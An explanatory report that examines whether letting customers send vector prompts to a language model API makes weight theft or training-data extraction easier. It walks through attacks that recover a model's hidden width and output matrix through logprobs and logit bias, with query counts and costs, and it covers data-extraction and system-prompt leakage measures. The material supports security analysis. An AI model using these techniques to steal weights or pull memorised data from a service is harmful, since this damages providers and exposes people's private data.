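# Do vector prompt inputs make a language model easier to copy or more likely to leak data?

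## Vector prompts and the services that accept them

A vector prompt, which many papers call a "soft prompt", is a short sequence of learned vectors, or lists of numbers, that someone feeds to a language model where it normally takes in words. Engineers use vector prompts to fit a model to a task, such as sorting film reviews by sentiment, without changing its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can do this, but customers of a closed model mostly cannot, because the owner keeps the weights private and sells access through an API, a programming interface that takes text and media files as input.

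Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce AI Research argue in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization* that providers should accept vector prompts alongside text. They say businesses want to adapt a model to many changing tasks, but text prompts grow long and brittle as developers add instructions and examples, and fine-tuning, which retrains the weights, is expensive to repeat. Providers also need to protect their weights and their training data, some of which the model may have memorised. The question is whether accepting vectors would help an attacker obtain either by sending inputs and seeing only the outputs.

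### One request from start to finish

When a user sends a text prompt such as "The capital of France is", a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its id number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each id to look up a row in a learned table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's embedding. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for an open-source program that serves language models, describes the same sequence from text to token ids to embeddings.

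Write V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d for the hidden width, the number of coordinates in the vectors a model works with internally. The embedding matrix E has V rows and d columns. A prompt of n tokens with ids t₁ to tₙ becomes n vectors:

X = (E[t₁], E[t₂], …, E[tₙ])

These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in n vectors of width d, moves information between positions by a mechanism called attention, and puts out n vectors of the same width. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the final position alone. This is the final hidden vector, h. The model multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has V rows and d columns:

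z = W h

The result z holds one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, with a temperature T that makes the choice more or less random:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The server draws one token according to these probabilities (most likely "Paris"), appends it to the prompt, and repeats the process for the next token. Logprobs are the logarithms of the probabilities at T = 1. They equal the logits minus a constant that is the same for every token.

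Most customers see only the sampled tokens, but some interfaces reveal more. OpenAI's *Create completion* reference page describes an interface for older models such as davinci-002. A caller can request the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and can add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token's logit before sampling. Both settings reveal more about z than the text alone does.

### Where a vector prompt enters

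With text input, each position in X can hold only one of V rows. The layers do not depend on that restriction and will process any vectors of width d. A vector prompt P consists of k such vectors, which usually go in front of the embedded text:

X′ = (P₁, …, Pₖ, E[t₁], …, E[tₙ])

According to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a page on the company's Dynamo serving software, text goes through the tokeniser and the embedding layer, while vectors undergo a validity check and go straight to the layers above. Those layers then run as they would for text. The vectors need not match any word's embedding, and a person can rarely read them as text.

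A vector prompt can take far more distinct values than a text prompt of the same length. In a model with hidden width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, twenty vectors contain 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, or 1,310,720 bits at 16 bits each. Twenty text tokens hold 20 × log₂(128,000), or about 340 bits. The ratio is nearly 3,900 to one, so a text prompt would need about 77,000 tokens to hold as many bits as the twenty vectors.

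That comparison counts possible inputs, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker learns, because a vast number of those inputs lead to the same next token. Fine control over the input may matter more than the number of possible inputs. A person editing text must replace one whole token with another, which changes the embedding abruptly. With vectors, they can change a single coordinate by the smallest step that 16 bits allow and compare the outputs before and after. This is the method of finite differences, which estimates a function's slope.

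### How people learn a vector prompt

Prompt tuning, the standard method, finds good values for P from labelled examples. The engineer freezes the model's weights and fills P with starting values. Each example pairs an input x with a right answer y. The model computes how probable it makes y, given P and x, and the training program adds up a loss over the examples:

L(P) = − Σ log p(y | P, x)

Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, works backwards through every layer to find the gradient of L: how much the loss would change with each of the numbers in P. The program then moves P a small step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss,

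P ← P − η ∇L(P)

and repeats until the loss stops falling. The finished prompt is a small file that its owner can attach to any later request. Only someone with white-box access, meaning the weights and the means to compute gradients with them, can follow this procedure.

Yang and colleagues tested how different types of prompt improve with more labelled data, using Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a sentiment task called SST-5. Prompts written by hand scored about the same however much data was available. Text prompts rewritten by an optimiser improved at first and then levelled off, while vector prompts kept improving as data was added. The researchers also plotted the model's attention with 32 learned vectors in front of the input, and found that later positions attended broadly to those vectors but only sparsely to a text prompt. The test covered one model and one task,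 and the vectors were trained using gradients, which a closed model's customers would not have. The researchers call the result a diagnostic upper bound.

Customers without access to gradients have to search for a good prompt. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early method for doing so. A program proposes a candidate P, sends it to the model with the labelled examples, computes a score from the outputs, and uses the scores so far to choose the next candidates. This is difficult because a prompt has so many coordinates. For the 20-vector prompt above, estimating a single gradient by nudging each coordinate in turn would take 81,920 extra evaluations. Sun and colleagues therefore had their program search a much smaller, randomly chosen subspace of the possible prompts.

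Yang and colleagues concede that this kind of black-box search generally does worse than gradient-based tuning, though they expect better algorithms to narrow the gap. The method also requires a service that accepts vectors as input. These vectors must match the model's hidden width, so a provider that accepts them directly has to publish that width. The provider could avoid this small disclosure by accepting vectors of another length and converting them on the server.

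### Sending vectors in and handing vectors out

Talk of "exposing" vector prompts runs together two arrangements that put different things at risk.

Accepting vectors from users gives an attacker more freedom in choosing inputs, but the service still returns the model's ordinary output. The assets at risk are the provider's weights and training data. Any attack has to go through queries, which the provider can count, limit and log.

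When a service hands out vectors, the recipient gets numbers that an optimiser computed from a particular set of examples, using the model's gradients. Suppose a provider tunes a prompt on a hospital's patient letters and returns the file to the hospital, which then shares it with a contractor. The contractor can study the file for as long as it likes. The first concern is that the file could reveal what is in the patient letters, which may never have been in the language model's training data.

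Yang and colleagues ask for the first of these. They want users to be able to "inject, reuse, and manage" fixed-length vectors, and they treat how users obtain the vectors as a separate matter, for which gradient tuning and black-box search are interchangeable. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a customer who wants the better results of gradient tuning on a closed model needs the provider to run it. The provider can then hand out the learned vectors, or store them and let the customer call them up by name. Storage would avoid both kinds of exposure, but it would tie the customer to whatever tuning the provider offers.

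### Control vectors

A control vector, or steering vector, also changes a model's behaviour through a list of d numbers, but it acts in a different place. The operator adds it to the model's internal activations, the vectors that pass between layers, at a chosen depth. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, give the common recipe. One collects N pairs of texts, of which xᵢ⁺ shows some trait (using bullet points, say) and xᵢ⁻ lacks it, records the activation h at layer ℓ for the last token of each, and subtracts one average from the other:

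v = (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ⁻)

At run time the operator adds α·v to the activations at layer ℓ, where α sets the strength. A control vector shifts the activations of tokens already in the input, whereas a vector prompt adds k vectors, which can all differ, at their own positions in the input sequence. Making a control vector by this method requires access to the activations, and therefore to the weights, though Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that users also download and apply vectors that others have computed.

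Papers use these terms differently. Yang and colleagues describe vector prompts as "control vectors injected at the input-encoding stage", which would be a contradiction in steering research, where control vectors are added between the model's layers. Their proposal covers only the input, so providers would not have to let customers add anything between the layers.

### What existing services accept

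The vLLM server, which runs open models, accepts prompt vectors if the operator turns the feature on with a start-up option. Users can then send vectors through both of the main request formats, Completions and Chat Completions. An earlier version accepted them only in Completions. In Completions, the vectors have to represent the whole prompt. The server doesn't add the markers that normally separate the system's instructions from the user's message, so the sender has to build them into the vectors if the model expects them. In Chat Completions, the server adds the markers itself, and vectors can appear anywhere in a message, next to ordinary text and even inside the system instructions. The vLLM project advises operators to enable the option only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine.

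NVIDIA offers the same function through vLLM in NIM, its packaged server for companies that host their own models, but only for Completions. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* page for NIM presents vectors as a privacy measure, in which a client converts sensitive text to embeddings before sending it. This claim is open to some doubt because NVIDIA's example computes the vectors with the public embedding layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and anyone with a copy of that layer could match each vector to its row and recover the token. The page also lists access to the model's embedding layer, or to a compatible embedding model, as a prerequisite. Customers of a closed model would not have that layer, so they would depend on search or on the provider.

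Support for control vectors is patchier. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v0* that standard vLLM does not allow activation steering, and they supply a plug-in that adds it. Another plug-in, listed on the Python package index (PyPI) as *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, takes steering vectors with each request. The server in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, can load control vectors from a file, with a strength and a range of layers. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, these are start-up options, so whoever runs the server sets them. In a feature request mirrored on Good First Issue, a user who steers the model during creative writing complains that every adjustment means restarting the server and reloading the model, and asks for control through the API. The request dates from December 2024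 and was still open in May 2026.

A few hosted services go further and let outsiders reach between the layers:

- Neuronpedia, a public platform for studying the insides of models, accepts a user's own vector together with a choice of model, layer and strength. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide gives an example with layer 20 of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, and sets a limit of 240 steering requests an hour. The platform also hands vectors out: the public page for Neuronpedia's *Assistant Vector for Llama 3.3 70 Instruct* (2026), which a user uploaded in January, has a field for the raw vector.
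- The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic service, runs researchers' own interventions on large shared models. The accompanying software, as NDIF describes it, gives access to activations, gradients and parameters, which goes well beyond anything a black-box attacker has. NDIF hosts versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and issues free keys.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, sold access to a service called Ember. As Goodfire's *Quickstart* explains, customers edited a model's "features", its internal units of computation. A notice from February 2026 at the head of Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* announces that the company has deprecated the API.

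The Neuronpedia and NDIF models named here have public weights that anyone can download, so these services offer little evidence about the risks to a closed model. However, a company could run a private model on its own vLLM server, turn on vector prompts and give customers access. This would be roughly what Yang and colleagues propose, and it would go against the advice in vLLM's documentation.

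The main closed providers document inputs other than vectors. OpenAI's older Completions interface takes a prompt as text or token ids, so a caller can skip the tokeniser but not the embedding matrix. Its newer interface takes text, images or files and lets callers request logprobs with the answer, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. Anthropic's *Messages* reference, as of June 2026, lists message blocks such as text, images, documents, search results and records of tool use. Part of a Gemini prompt can hold text or inline data such as images and audio, according to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, and the request format in its *Generate content with the Gemini API* includes settings for returning logprobs.

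Images somewhat complicate the contrast between text and vectors. Models that handle pictures usually use an encoder to turn the pixels into vectors, which enter the model's layers alongside the token embeddings. A customer who uploads a picture therefore already sends a large input that can be adjusted in small steps. But the provider's encoder produces the vectors, and the customer cannot choose them.

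## The black-box threat model and the case that vectors add no risk

Yang and colleagues answer the security worry with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do, already knows and wants. They assume black-box access, in which the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see weights, gradients or internal activations. They call this the standard setting for commercial services. Black-box access only partly defines a threat model, though, and researchers who assume it make quite different assumptions about the rest.

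### What "black-box" leaves open

Black-box attackers may see very different outputs depending on the API. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, a study of how language models leak training text, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) compared the access that several commercial APIs gave. OpenAI's API for GPT-5 gave no token probabilities and no control over sampling. Anthropic's gave some control over sampling but no probabilities. The APIs for GPT-4 and Gemini gave control over sampling and the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens.

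Papers also differ in the query budgets they assume and how they count them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, count tokens, which determine the bill, separately from queries, which determine how long an attack takes under a rate limit. They also assume that the attacker learns nothing from side channels such as response times. Other researchers give the attacker more access. Carlini's group cites work from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. Only some papers assume that the provider monitors for suspicious traffic.

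Vector prompts change the permitted inputs, a condition that many papers leave unstated. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that the attacks relied on widely varying assumptions. It sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target interactively, how detailed the target's answers are, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with. It has no category for permitted inputs. The omission matters little for image classifiers, because their input is already a grid of numbers that an attacker can adjust.

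The omission matters more in work on weight extraction. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, ask what an attacker can recover with "oracle (black-box) access" to a small network. They assume that the network computes in 64-bit arithmetic and that the attacker can submit any vector of real numbers, which they call "full-domain inputs". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes an attack that needs only the predicted class instead of the network's raw score, but it still assumes full-domain inputs.

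Carlini and colleagues' 2024 work on production language models also assumes black-box access, but the attacker can submit only sequences of tokens. They give this as one of five reasons why earlier attacks do not carry over to such models, since finite differences are impractical with token inputs. The other reasons are the models' activation functions, their far greater size, the limited precision of their outputs, and components such as attention that the attacks cannot handle. A service that accepted vectors would remove only the first of these five obstacles.

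In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks messages, sees their encrypted forms and tries to work out the key. Cryptographers have long considered this attacker stronger than one who sees messages and their encryptions but can't choose the messages, even though the encrypted messages are the same size in both cases. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argue that weight extraction is the same kind of problem, with the weights in place of the key. They also observe that researchers who build encrypted prediction services often assume, without saying so, that the predictions leak little in total.

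### Three threat models compared

A "grey-box" attacker knows part of the model in advance. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, consider a company that takes a public encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, and adds a private layer that sorts texts into classes. The attacker can query the finished classifier and has the public encoder's weights.

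| | Yang and colleagues (2026) | Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Any information that leaks from the model | The hidden width and the final layer | A copy of a private text classifier |
| Prior knowledge | No weights, gradients or activations | Nothing about the weights | The weights of the public encoder |
| Permitted inputs | Text or vector prompts | Sequences of tokens, in some cases with a bias on chosen logits | Text |
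| Returned outputs | Generated outputs, form unspecified | All logits, top logprobs or no logprobs, depending on the attack | Logits or log probabilities for every class |
| Query budget | Limited, with no figure given | No fixed limit, but a count of tokens and queries | Varies, with 1,536 queries in one main test |
| Monitoring | In place | Rate limits and filters as a reason to keep attacks efficient | Not modelled, but ordinary sentences work as queries |
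| Side channels | Not mentioned | Ruled out | Not used |

The labels in these papers describe what the attacker knows but not which inputs the attacker may send. Two papers that both use the label "black-box" allow different inputs.

In their grey-box work, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that an attacker can recover the weights of a classifier's last layer by knowing the vectors that reach it, without choosing them. Finite differences would require control over those vectors, which text inputs don't give. Instead, the attacker runs a sentence through the public encoder to get its vector, sends the same sentence to the API, and repeats this until there are enough pairs of vectors and outputs to solve for the weights as a system of linear equations.

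When the company had left the encoder unchanged, the copy agreed with the target on every test input. This took at most twice as many queries as the encoder's width, or 1,536 for the 768-coordinate version of BERT, a language model from Google. The copies were less faithful when the company had retrained the encoder along with the last layer. The queries were ordinary sentences, so the provider could hardly have told the attack from normal use. The result gives some support to Yang and colleagues, because an attacker can sometimes do with text what seemed to require chosen vectors. But the attacker needs a public copy of nearly the whole model.

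### The argument of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues cite practical benefits of vector prompts besides the steadier gains from labelled examples in their SST-5 test. A short vector prompt takes less computation to process than a long text prompt and leaves more of the model's context window free. A single copy of the model can also serve many tasks, with a different vector prompt for each.

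Yang and colleagues base their security argument on a black-box attacker and a provider that monitors queries and limits their number and rate. They chose these conditions to match existing text APIs, so that any extra risk would have to come from the vectors themselves.

This attacker can learn only from the outputs. They argue that accepting vectors doesn't change the set of possible outputs, the sampling procedure, or the model's mapping from inputs to outputs, so the output channel's capacity and the limits on potential leakage stay the same. They accept that vectors may help someone find a particular behaviour sooner, but they call this a difference in search efficiency rather than information capacity, and they say it doesn't alter "the fundamental limits of what can be observed through outputs".

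Yang and colleagues write that they "do not claim a formal proof of risk equivalence," adding that such guarantees are generally unattainable when an attacker can adapt each query to earlier answers. They also say the worry that vectors would allow more precise probing is well founded.

Their conclusions differ in strength, however. In the main security section, they claim that vectors introduce no "qualitatively new form of observability", which could be true even if vectors made a known attack a thousand times easier. A page later, in reply to objections, they call vector prompts "risk-equivalent" to text prompts under comparable access. A provider deciding whether to accept vectors would need this stronger claim, but the argument from capacity does not establish it.

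The paper dates from March 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists it for that year as a *Position* paper, its label for papers that argue for a view. It appears to have no public reviews or published replies. The lack of a published rebuttal or dedicated attack is only weak evidence that the interface is safe, because language models that accept vectors from strangers are a neglected setting for attack research. Suya and colleagues found that this research clusters in a few popular settings. In another neglected setting, where an image classifier returns scores for its top few classes, they devised the best attack to date, but it still did worse than existing attacks that see only the winning label. Those existing attacks had less information but used better-developed methods.

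### What the limit on outputs rules out

Information theory can make the claim about capacity exact. Let S be the secret, which might be the model's weights or a phone number from its training data, and let R₁ to R_N be the replies to N queries. The mutual information I(S; R) measures, in bits, how much the replies reduce an observer's uncertainty about S. If each reply is one token from a vocabulary of V tokens, then

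I(S; R₁, …, R_N) = Σₙ I(S; Rₙ | R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁) ≤ N log₂ V

Each term in the sum is the information one reply adds to the earlier ones, so the formula also covers an attacker who chooses each query based on the replies so far. A reply can add at most log₂ V bits because it is one of V possible tokens. Yang and colleagues are right that this limit stays the same when a provider accepts vectors, because it doesn't depend on which inputs are permitted.

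But the limit is very loose. GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues, which makes log₂ V a little under 17 bits. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each holds 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so a complete copy would take a minimum of about 7.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, that would cost about $75,000.

This limit alone would not stop someone with $75,000 from extracting the whole model. In practice, the 2024 attack recovered only the final layer of two older OpenAI models, even though it used logprobs, which carry more information than a sampled token. The attackers got no further because it is hard to find queries whose answers reveal useful information about the weights, and how hard it is depends on which inputs the service permits.

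For short secrets the limit offers no protection at all. A ten-digit phone number amounts to 33 bits, which two tokens can carry.

The limit has little to do with inputs, as an extreme case shows. If a service accepted only one fixed prompt and returned one token each time, a customer who sent that prompt a million times would learn only how likely each reply is. The formula would still allow for almost 17 million bits of leakage, the same as for a service that accepted every possible text.

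### A threshold with one-bit answers

A toy example, which is not a result about language models, shows how leakage can grow as the set of inputs grows, even if the outputs stay the same.

A machine holds a secret number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When someone submits a number x, the machine returns 1 if x is at least θ and 0 otherwise, so each reply gives at most one bit of information about θ.

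Suppose first that the machine accepts only 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. An observer can ask about 1/2, then about whichever of the other two is on the same side of 1/2 as θ. The two answers narrow θ to a quarter of the range. The observer can then predict the answer to every later query, so the machine never reveals more than two bits.

If it accepts any real number, the observer can halve the remaining interval with every query. If θ is 0.3, the first five queries, with replies in parentheses, are 0.5 (1), 0.25 (0), 0.375 (1), 0.3125 (1) and 0.28125 (0), which leave an interval 1/32 wide. Ten queries locate θ to within 1/1024.

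| Queries | Width of the interval with three permitted inputs | Width with any real input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/1024 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 1/1,048,576 |

Over ten queries, both versions of the machine can output ten bits, but one reveals two bits about θ and the other reveals ten. Equal output capacity therefore does not imply equal total leakage. This is not a difference in search efficiency, because more queries would not close the gap. Yang and colleagues' distinction does not cover this case, in which new inputs reveal information that the old ones never could.

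The halving method comes from a standard example that Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) use in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* to show the value of choosing one's own queries. Finding the threshold with error ε takes roughly 1/ε inputs if they are drawn at random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if they are chosen. For an error of 1/1024, that is around a thousand inputs versus ten. They argue that an attacker on a prediction service can choose inputs freely, since they don't have to be realistic. This is only partly true of a text API, which lets the attacker send any text but not arbitrary vectors.

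The step from three inputs to infinitely many exaggerates the change a language model's provider would make by accepting vectors. A ten-token text prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 already has 10⁵⁰ possible values. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues argue similarly in a footnote that a model can produce more distinct embeddings of texts than its number format can represent, so they do not expect a shortage of different inputs to hamper their attack. Text may therefore offer all the variety an attacker could use, but it does not let the attacker make a small, controlled change, and finding a text that produces a desired internal vector may be very hard.

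Deployed services do not accept numbers with unlimited precision either. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the values between 1/2 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If the machine stored x in bfloat16, a search in the upper half of the range would make no further progress after eight queries.

Research does suggest that vector prompts give a model inputs unlike those it gets from text. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that learned vectors lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) suggests this is because tokens are so sparse that a learned vector will almost certainly lie far from all of them, in space the model never encounters during training. Replacing each learned vector with its nearest token produced gibberish, and prompting the model with that gibberish gave none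 of the improvement that the vectors had.

So a service that accepts vectors accepts a larger set of inputs than one that accepts only text. It cannot leak less to an attacker who knows the token embeddings, because that attacker can still send ordinary text in vector form. Neither of these papers measured whether the additional inputs reveal anything useful about the weights or the training data.

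### When the cost of an attack defines the risk

Even if vectors revealed no new information and only made attacks faster, they would still matter to the provider. Attackers pay for queries and run into rate limits, so cutting the number of queries from a billion to a thousand can turn an attack that may never happen into one that takes an afternoon.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connect the number of queries to the information that each one leaks. They define the leakage per query as the highest mutual information that any permitted input yields. With A for the set of permitted inputs,

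I_max = max over x in A of I(R; S | x)

Adding inputs to A can raise this maximum but cannot lower it. In this respect the measure differs from output capacity, which takes no account of A. Kaneko and Baldwin then derive a minimum number of queries for learning S with a probability of error no higher than ε:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I_max

This cannot be a strict minimum in every case. If S is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the reply gives that answer without noise, one query is enough, whereas the formula would demand seven for an error of 1 per cent. Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for a secret with K equally likely values, which rests on a standard result called Fano's inequality and avoids this problem. With I for the leakage per query, it reads

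N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Neither formula captures every effect of the permitted inputs. In the threshold example, I_max is one bit for both versions of the machine because both accept 1/2 as a first query. I_max measures how much the best first query can reveal and leaves out what later queries can add.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their theory on seven language models, with attacks that tried to reveal hidden system prompts, get past safety training, or recover text that the researchers had made a model forget. Attackers who saw only the answer needed about a thousand queries, those who saw logits needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. These differences came from how much the output showed attackers, which vector prompts would not increase.

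The same experiments also compared two ways of choosing prompts, which is more relevant to the dispute about vectors. Attacks that used each reply to improve the next prompt needed proportionally fewer queries as the leakage rose. Attacks that only rephrased the request needed far more queries, even when the model returned the same kinds of output, because their inputs were less well chosen. All the prompts were text, though, and none of the attacks targeted the model's weights, so the results do not show how much vectors would help an attacker.

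Liu and colleagues go further and define the risk of data extraction by its cost. They borrow from cryptography, where a system has b-bit security if every attack with cost n and probability of success p satisfies n/p ≥ 2ᵇ. By analogy, they call a language model's API (l, b)-inextractable if any black-box attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries, on average, to make it output a protected passage of l tokens. If p* is the success rate of the best possible single query against the most exposed passage, then

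b = −log₂ p*

and n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the best text prompt extracts a certain passage once in 1,048,576 attempts. Then b is 20, and an attacker would need about a million queries on average. If some vector prompt raised the success rate to one in 1,024, b would drop to 10 and the average to about a thousand queries. The model's vocabulary and output capacity would not change. This definition measures risk by search efficiency, which Yang and colleagues set aside.

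To estimate b, Liu and colleagues run the model once over a protected text and record the rank of each correct next token among the model's predictions. An attacker who controls the sampling settings can restrict the choice to the top r tokens and raise the temperature until all of them are about equally likely. A correct token of rank r then has a probability of about 1/r. The chance of producing the whole passage is the product of these probabilities. A passage whose tokens have ranks 1, 1, 2 and 4 would come out once in eight attempts, so its b is 3. Real attackers don't know the ranks in advance, and the estimate is meant as a worst case.

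The measured risk depended on both the model and the interface. In tests with passages from books, 20 per cent were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B at b = 32. The figure fell to 0.4 per cent for a version with further training, some of it aimed at reducing verbatim recall. Restricting what the API offered, with no further change to the weights, reduced it to 0.03 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a better text prompt would make extraction easier. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on a collection of emails and tried to make it reproduce passages from them. Optimised prompts took hundreds of times more queries but did barely better than the text that originally preceded each passage.

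The tests did not include vectors, so their results may not apply to them. The definition covers any black-box attacker, but the estimates of b come from the ranks that a model assigns after ordinary text. Putting a vector prompt before the same passage could change those ranks, so a provider that began to accept vectors would have to measure b again.

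## Recovering weights from outputs when the input is text

Attackers can recover part of a commercial model's weights without vector prompts. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues sent ordinary tokens to OpenAI's models and reconstructed the output matrix W of two of them. The attack works because W has far more rows (V, often 100,000 or more) than columns (d, usually a few thousand). This makes the logits highly redundant, and an attacker can use that redundancy to find d.

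### A vocabulary of five and a hidden width of two

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row in W with the final hidden vector h, which depends on the prompt.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (2, 1) | Prompt B, h = (1, 3) | Prompt C, h = (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
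| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −4 |

An attacker sees the logits but not W or h. In every row, the logit for prompt C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B. The logits for a fourth prompt would also be a mixture of those for A and B, because each set of logits comes from a vector with only two coordinates. All the sets therefore lie on a plane in five-dimensional space. The attacker collects sets of logits until every new one is a mixture of earlier ones. The number of independent sets is the hidden width.

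The same answers nearly give away the matrix. Put columns A and B side by side, and the result is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix G, whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know those vectors and can't undo the multiplication. More queries would not help, because

W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

so a model with output matrix WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would give exactly the same answers. This is what researchers mean by recovering a matrix "up to a linear transformation". For a model with a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, G contains about 17 million unknown numbers, compared with 410 million in W.

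An attacker can in principle narrow down G. Many models normalise the final hidden vectors, which places them on a sphere, and G stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that fitting the ellipsoid removes the stretching and leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. This cuts the number of unknowns by about half, but Carlini and colleagues had an efficient algorithm only for the cruder recovery that leaves G unknown.

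Rounding errors in a real model keep later answers from being perfect mixtures of earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in a set of answers and measures how much the answers vary along each. The variation drops sharply after the d-th direction, which gives an estimate of the model's width. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack reported 757 instead of the nominal 768, and the researchers found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

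### Getting the logits out of a restricted API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned every logit. OpenAI's returned the top five logprobs and accepted a logit bias. A large bias B pushes an unlikely token i into the top five, next to the prompt's most likely token R. If the API then returns logprobs y_R and y_i, the true gap between the two logits is

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

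With a bias of 30 and returned logprobs of −20.5 for R and −0.5 for i, the gap between the two tokens' unbiased logits is 10. Logprobs differ from logits by a constant that is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Each query measures four tokens against R. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attack needs slightly more than d prompts. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker can measure a sample of slightly more than d tokens.

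The researchers also tested stricter interfaces. In the first, the API returned a single logprob and allowed only a bias of −1. Lowering a token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of that change reveals the lowered token's probability. This method recovered about 6 bits of precision per logit, compared with 23 bits for the method above. In the second, the API returned no logprobs, and the attacker adjusted the biases until a different token became the most likely. The best version of this attack recovered 18 bits per logit with fewer than four queries for each logit. Hiding the logprobs therefore would not have stopped the attack as long as customers could still bias the logits.

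### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to test five models and confirmed that the widths they found were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Queries to find the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
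| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the researchers solved for G to align their matrix with the real one, which they could do only because OpenAI helped check the result. After alignment, the typical error per entry was less than 0.001. To protect the weights, they did not extract the other three models' matrices. They also deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, which suggests that it considered even a model's width worth protecting.

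Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The same query to OpenAI's service could return any of several slightly different answers, so they had to work out which one each response belonged to. The variation dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650 dimensions, but they put the true width at 4,096, reasoning that corrupted answers can only make the width look larger and that designers usually choose powers of two. The second reason is weak, since OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. They also guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of that width are about that size.

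Finlayson and colleagues also showed that knowing the subspace reduces the number of API calls needed to get a full output. In the five-token model, token 3's logit is always the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and tokens 4 and 5 follow fixed rules too, so two logits determine the other three. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated that a full output would take about 800 calls once the subspace was known, instead of 20,000 or more. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an attacker who uses such compressed output to recover a hidden prompt rather than the weights.

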